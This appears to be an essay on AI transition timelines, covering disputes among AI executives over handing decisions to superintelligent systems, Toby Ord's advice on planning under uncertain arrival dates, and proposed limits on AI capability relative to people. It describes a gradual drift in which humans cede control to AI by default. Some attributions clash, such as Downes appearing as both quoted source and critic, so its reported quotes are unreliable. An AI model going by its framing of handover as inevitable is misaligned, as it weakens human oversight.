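In November 2026 AI executives argued openly about whether people should ever hand decisions to superintelligent machines. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand over authority safely instead of fighting to keep it. As an example, supporters of this view argue that once statistics show self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive far less, if at all. Amodei had said in February that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, though he has also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

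Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will to AI. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, he opposes letting AI govern society but has mixed views on letting it do particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He would also consider slowing or stopping some uses to limit disruption to jobs. He accused his rivals of repeating slogans about human control while building the same kinds of products.

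The distinction between governing and doing a task is clear at any one moment, but thirty years could blur it, because an office can automate one task at a time without anyone ever voting to let AI govern. In a hypothetical office that decides who receives disability benefits, an AI checks the forms for errors in year 1. By year 8 it recommends a decision in each case, and its recommendations are more consistent than the staff's. By year 15 the officials approve 99% of them without reading the file. By year 25 nobody in the office could decide a difficult case without the AI.

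In a long transition, people can collect millions of miles of evidence about self-driving cars before they hand over the wheel. That evidence makes each handover safer but also harder to refuse. An institution that always gives a decision to whichever party makes fewer errors will eventually give nearly all of its decisions to machines, unless it has decided in advance that people should keep some for other reasons.

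Publicly, the leading companies say much the same thing. Sam Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", and EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026) reports his warning that control could pass to AI by accident or by design. Their employees may be less determined to keep people in control. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports a lecture in which Ball said that the industry largely accepts a future where AI takes increasing control of companies and governing bodies, because people think it is inevitable rather than good. In *Handing over humanity* (2026), the writer Ruxandra Teslo describes a man building AI at one of the big companies who told her that rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he could see no other once superintelligence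 exists.

Outsiders disagree about what to make of the denials. Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that one can reasonably infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. He cites Teslo's guess that 30 to 40% of people in AI safety support one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, accepts that most companies know a handover is a bad and unwanted solution, but thinks they have no better one. The only less bad alternative he knows of is not to build superintelligence.

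The length of the transition would influence who settles this dispute. If superintelligence follows human-level AI within a year, a few companies and perhaps a president will decide, or the handover will happen by default. Over thirty years, voters would get several chances to decide which powers must stay with people. Williams says that a handover is extremely unpopular with the public, so a slow transition would give opponents a real chance to stop it, but they would have to act while officials still know how to do the jobs being handed over.

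### Planning without a date

In *Broad Timelines*, published in March 2026, Ord advises on how to plan for transformative AI when nobody knows the date it will arrive. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years, or roughly 2029 to 2126. That interval covers when the change will come, not how long it will take.

Ord thinks that naming one year misleads people. His example is Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast of when AI will match top experts at virtually all mental tasks. The most likely year was 2028, with only a 27% chance that it would have happened by then. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. "Four years" would report the median accurately, but most people would hear "between three and five". Kokotajlo's group has since moved its dates much earlier, which rather supports Ord's warning against relying on a single date.

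The forecast gave a 28% chance for the current American presidential term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later. A planner who picked the most likely term and ignored the others would be wrong about two times in three. If a widely reported year passes without the predicted event, people may dismiss both the forecasters and the danger. Ord expects some of this in 2027, because so many people took the scenario *AI 2027* as a firm prediction.

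Ord warns officials not to respond to this uncertainty by choosing whichever credible date suits them, like a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. He also warns them not to wait for the experts to agree, because he thinks the uncertainty is unlikely to clear up until the events have begun, when only crude measures will be left.

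He recommends hedging instead. People are least prepared for an early arrival, so society should give that case more attention than its probability alone would justify. He believes governments, universities and civil society give it too little attention, while specialists in AI safety may give it too much, to the point of betting everything on an early date.

Ord argues that this would be a mistake because many valuable projects are slow. His examples include founding a research field, training students, writing a book and rising through a large organisation. When he first met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance, which Ord had never heard of. It now has hundreds of practitioners. Ord nearly didn't write *The Precipice*, his book on threats to humanity's survival, because he feared AGI might come too soon for the book to matter.

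Ord estimates that a new book takes about five years to have an effect, and he gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within that time. If the book would be worthless afterwards, it keeps 80% of its expected value, so it is still the better choice if it would otherwise do more than 1.25 times (1/0.8) as much good as a quick project. A project that pays off only in 2038, his median year, would have to do twice as much good. Ord adds that work on AI safety is more neglected now than it will be later, which favours acting soon. Even so, he guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years should stick with it about half the time.

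Some of this advice depends on the date being uncertain, and some would apply to a long transition even if everyone knew the dates. Two invented forecasters illustrate the difference. Ana expects a single week of change sometime between 2030 and 2060, while Ben expects steady change throughout those years.

| Ord's advice | Ana: one week, unknown date | Ben: thirty years, known dates |
|---|---|---|
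| Don't plan around one year | Yes, give a range | Yes, but give a beginning and an end |
| Hedge against early arrival | Yes, the week may come in 2030 | No, he knows when it starts |
| Act before the uncertainty clears | Yes, there may be no warning | Less urgent, except where early choices are hard to reverse |
| Start slow projects | Yes, if they will probably finish before the week comes | Yes, even if they finish halfway through |
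| Don't tie plans to today's leaders and companies | Yes, if the week comes late | Yes, they will change during the transition |

The length of the transition matters most for slow projects. Ord reduces the value of a book because it might appear too late, and he expects transformative AI to disrupt plans that finish after it arrives. That is right in Ana's world, where a law student who graduates the month after the week of change has trained for a world that no longer exists. In Ben's world, a student who graduates in 2035 can spend 25 years helping courts adapt, so being late reduces the value of a project much less. Hedging is valuable only when the date is unknown, so Ben doesn't need it. Real planners know neither the date nor the length, so they have reasons both to hedge and to start slow projects.

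### Could people choose a slower passage?

If a gradual passage is safer, people might try to arrange one. Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that AI's dangers depend on the choices of those who build and govern it. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, though the company still considers it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

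Downes (2026) quotes the proposal's two principles in *People must remain in control of the future*. There should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each threshold. Constantin explains that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

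Under these rules, AI would improve up to a limit, stay there until the safeguards were ready, and then improve again. The length of the passage would depend on how long each wait lasted. If safety researchers, helped by AI, solved each problem within months, the whole passage could still be over in a few years. Stretching a three-year passage to thirty would require waits totaling 27 years, and the agreement would have to last through nearly seven presidential terms.

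Altman and Brockman left the hardest parts open. Constantin notes that they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it or what would happen to one that didn't. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, considers the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. He has a point if each company judges its own safeguards, but he is too harsh if somebody independent decides when a limit may rise, because companies would have to obey the limit until then.

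OpenAI suggests measuring perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, but Davidmanheim objects that the companies' scores aren't comparable. Models process text in small pieces called tokens, and Anthropic's models split each word into more of them. If one company's model divides a passage into 1,000 tokens and another's divides it into 1,500, the second will have a lower average error per token even when both predict the whole passage equally well. Scoring the error per letter would solve this problem, but each company would still be testing its models on its own private code.

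Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, raised a more serious objection on 4 December. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports his warning that a cap on the first stage of training, in which models learn to predict text, would push companies towards reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards models for high-scoring answers. He thinks that could be more dangerous. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have nearly the same prediction score, so a limit on prediction alone would not have distinguished between them. Yet Anthropic's index of ability puts them at 127 and 142.5, a difference that comes from later training. Pachocki had asked for limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", so the objection applies more to the emphasis on perplexity than to the whole idea.

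Critics also question whether the industry should set its own pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI's dangers worse, but points out that Amodei's company is winning that competition. A limit that kept the companies in their current order would benefit the leader. Kaplan's reply to OpenAI does include outside evaluators, which OpenAI's proposals lack.

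Companies have shown they can slow down for a while. OpenAI says its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic had also delayed training. Each company made its own decision, and nothing suggests that either would have held for years while rivals went ahead.

A limit would get harder to enforce over the decades. Suppose training a system at the limit costs $1 billion today and the cost halves every year. After ten years it would cost about $1 million, and an agreement that began with a handful of companies would have to bind thousands of firms, universities and governments, including some that never signed it. A slowdown would reduce the research that makes training cheaper, but better chips and published methods would still spread. Such limits could plausibly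 add several years to a short passage, giving people more time to improve safeguards and pass laws. To make the passage last thirty years, governments would need inspections and penalties that nobody has yet agreed on.
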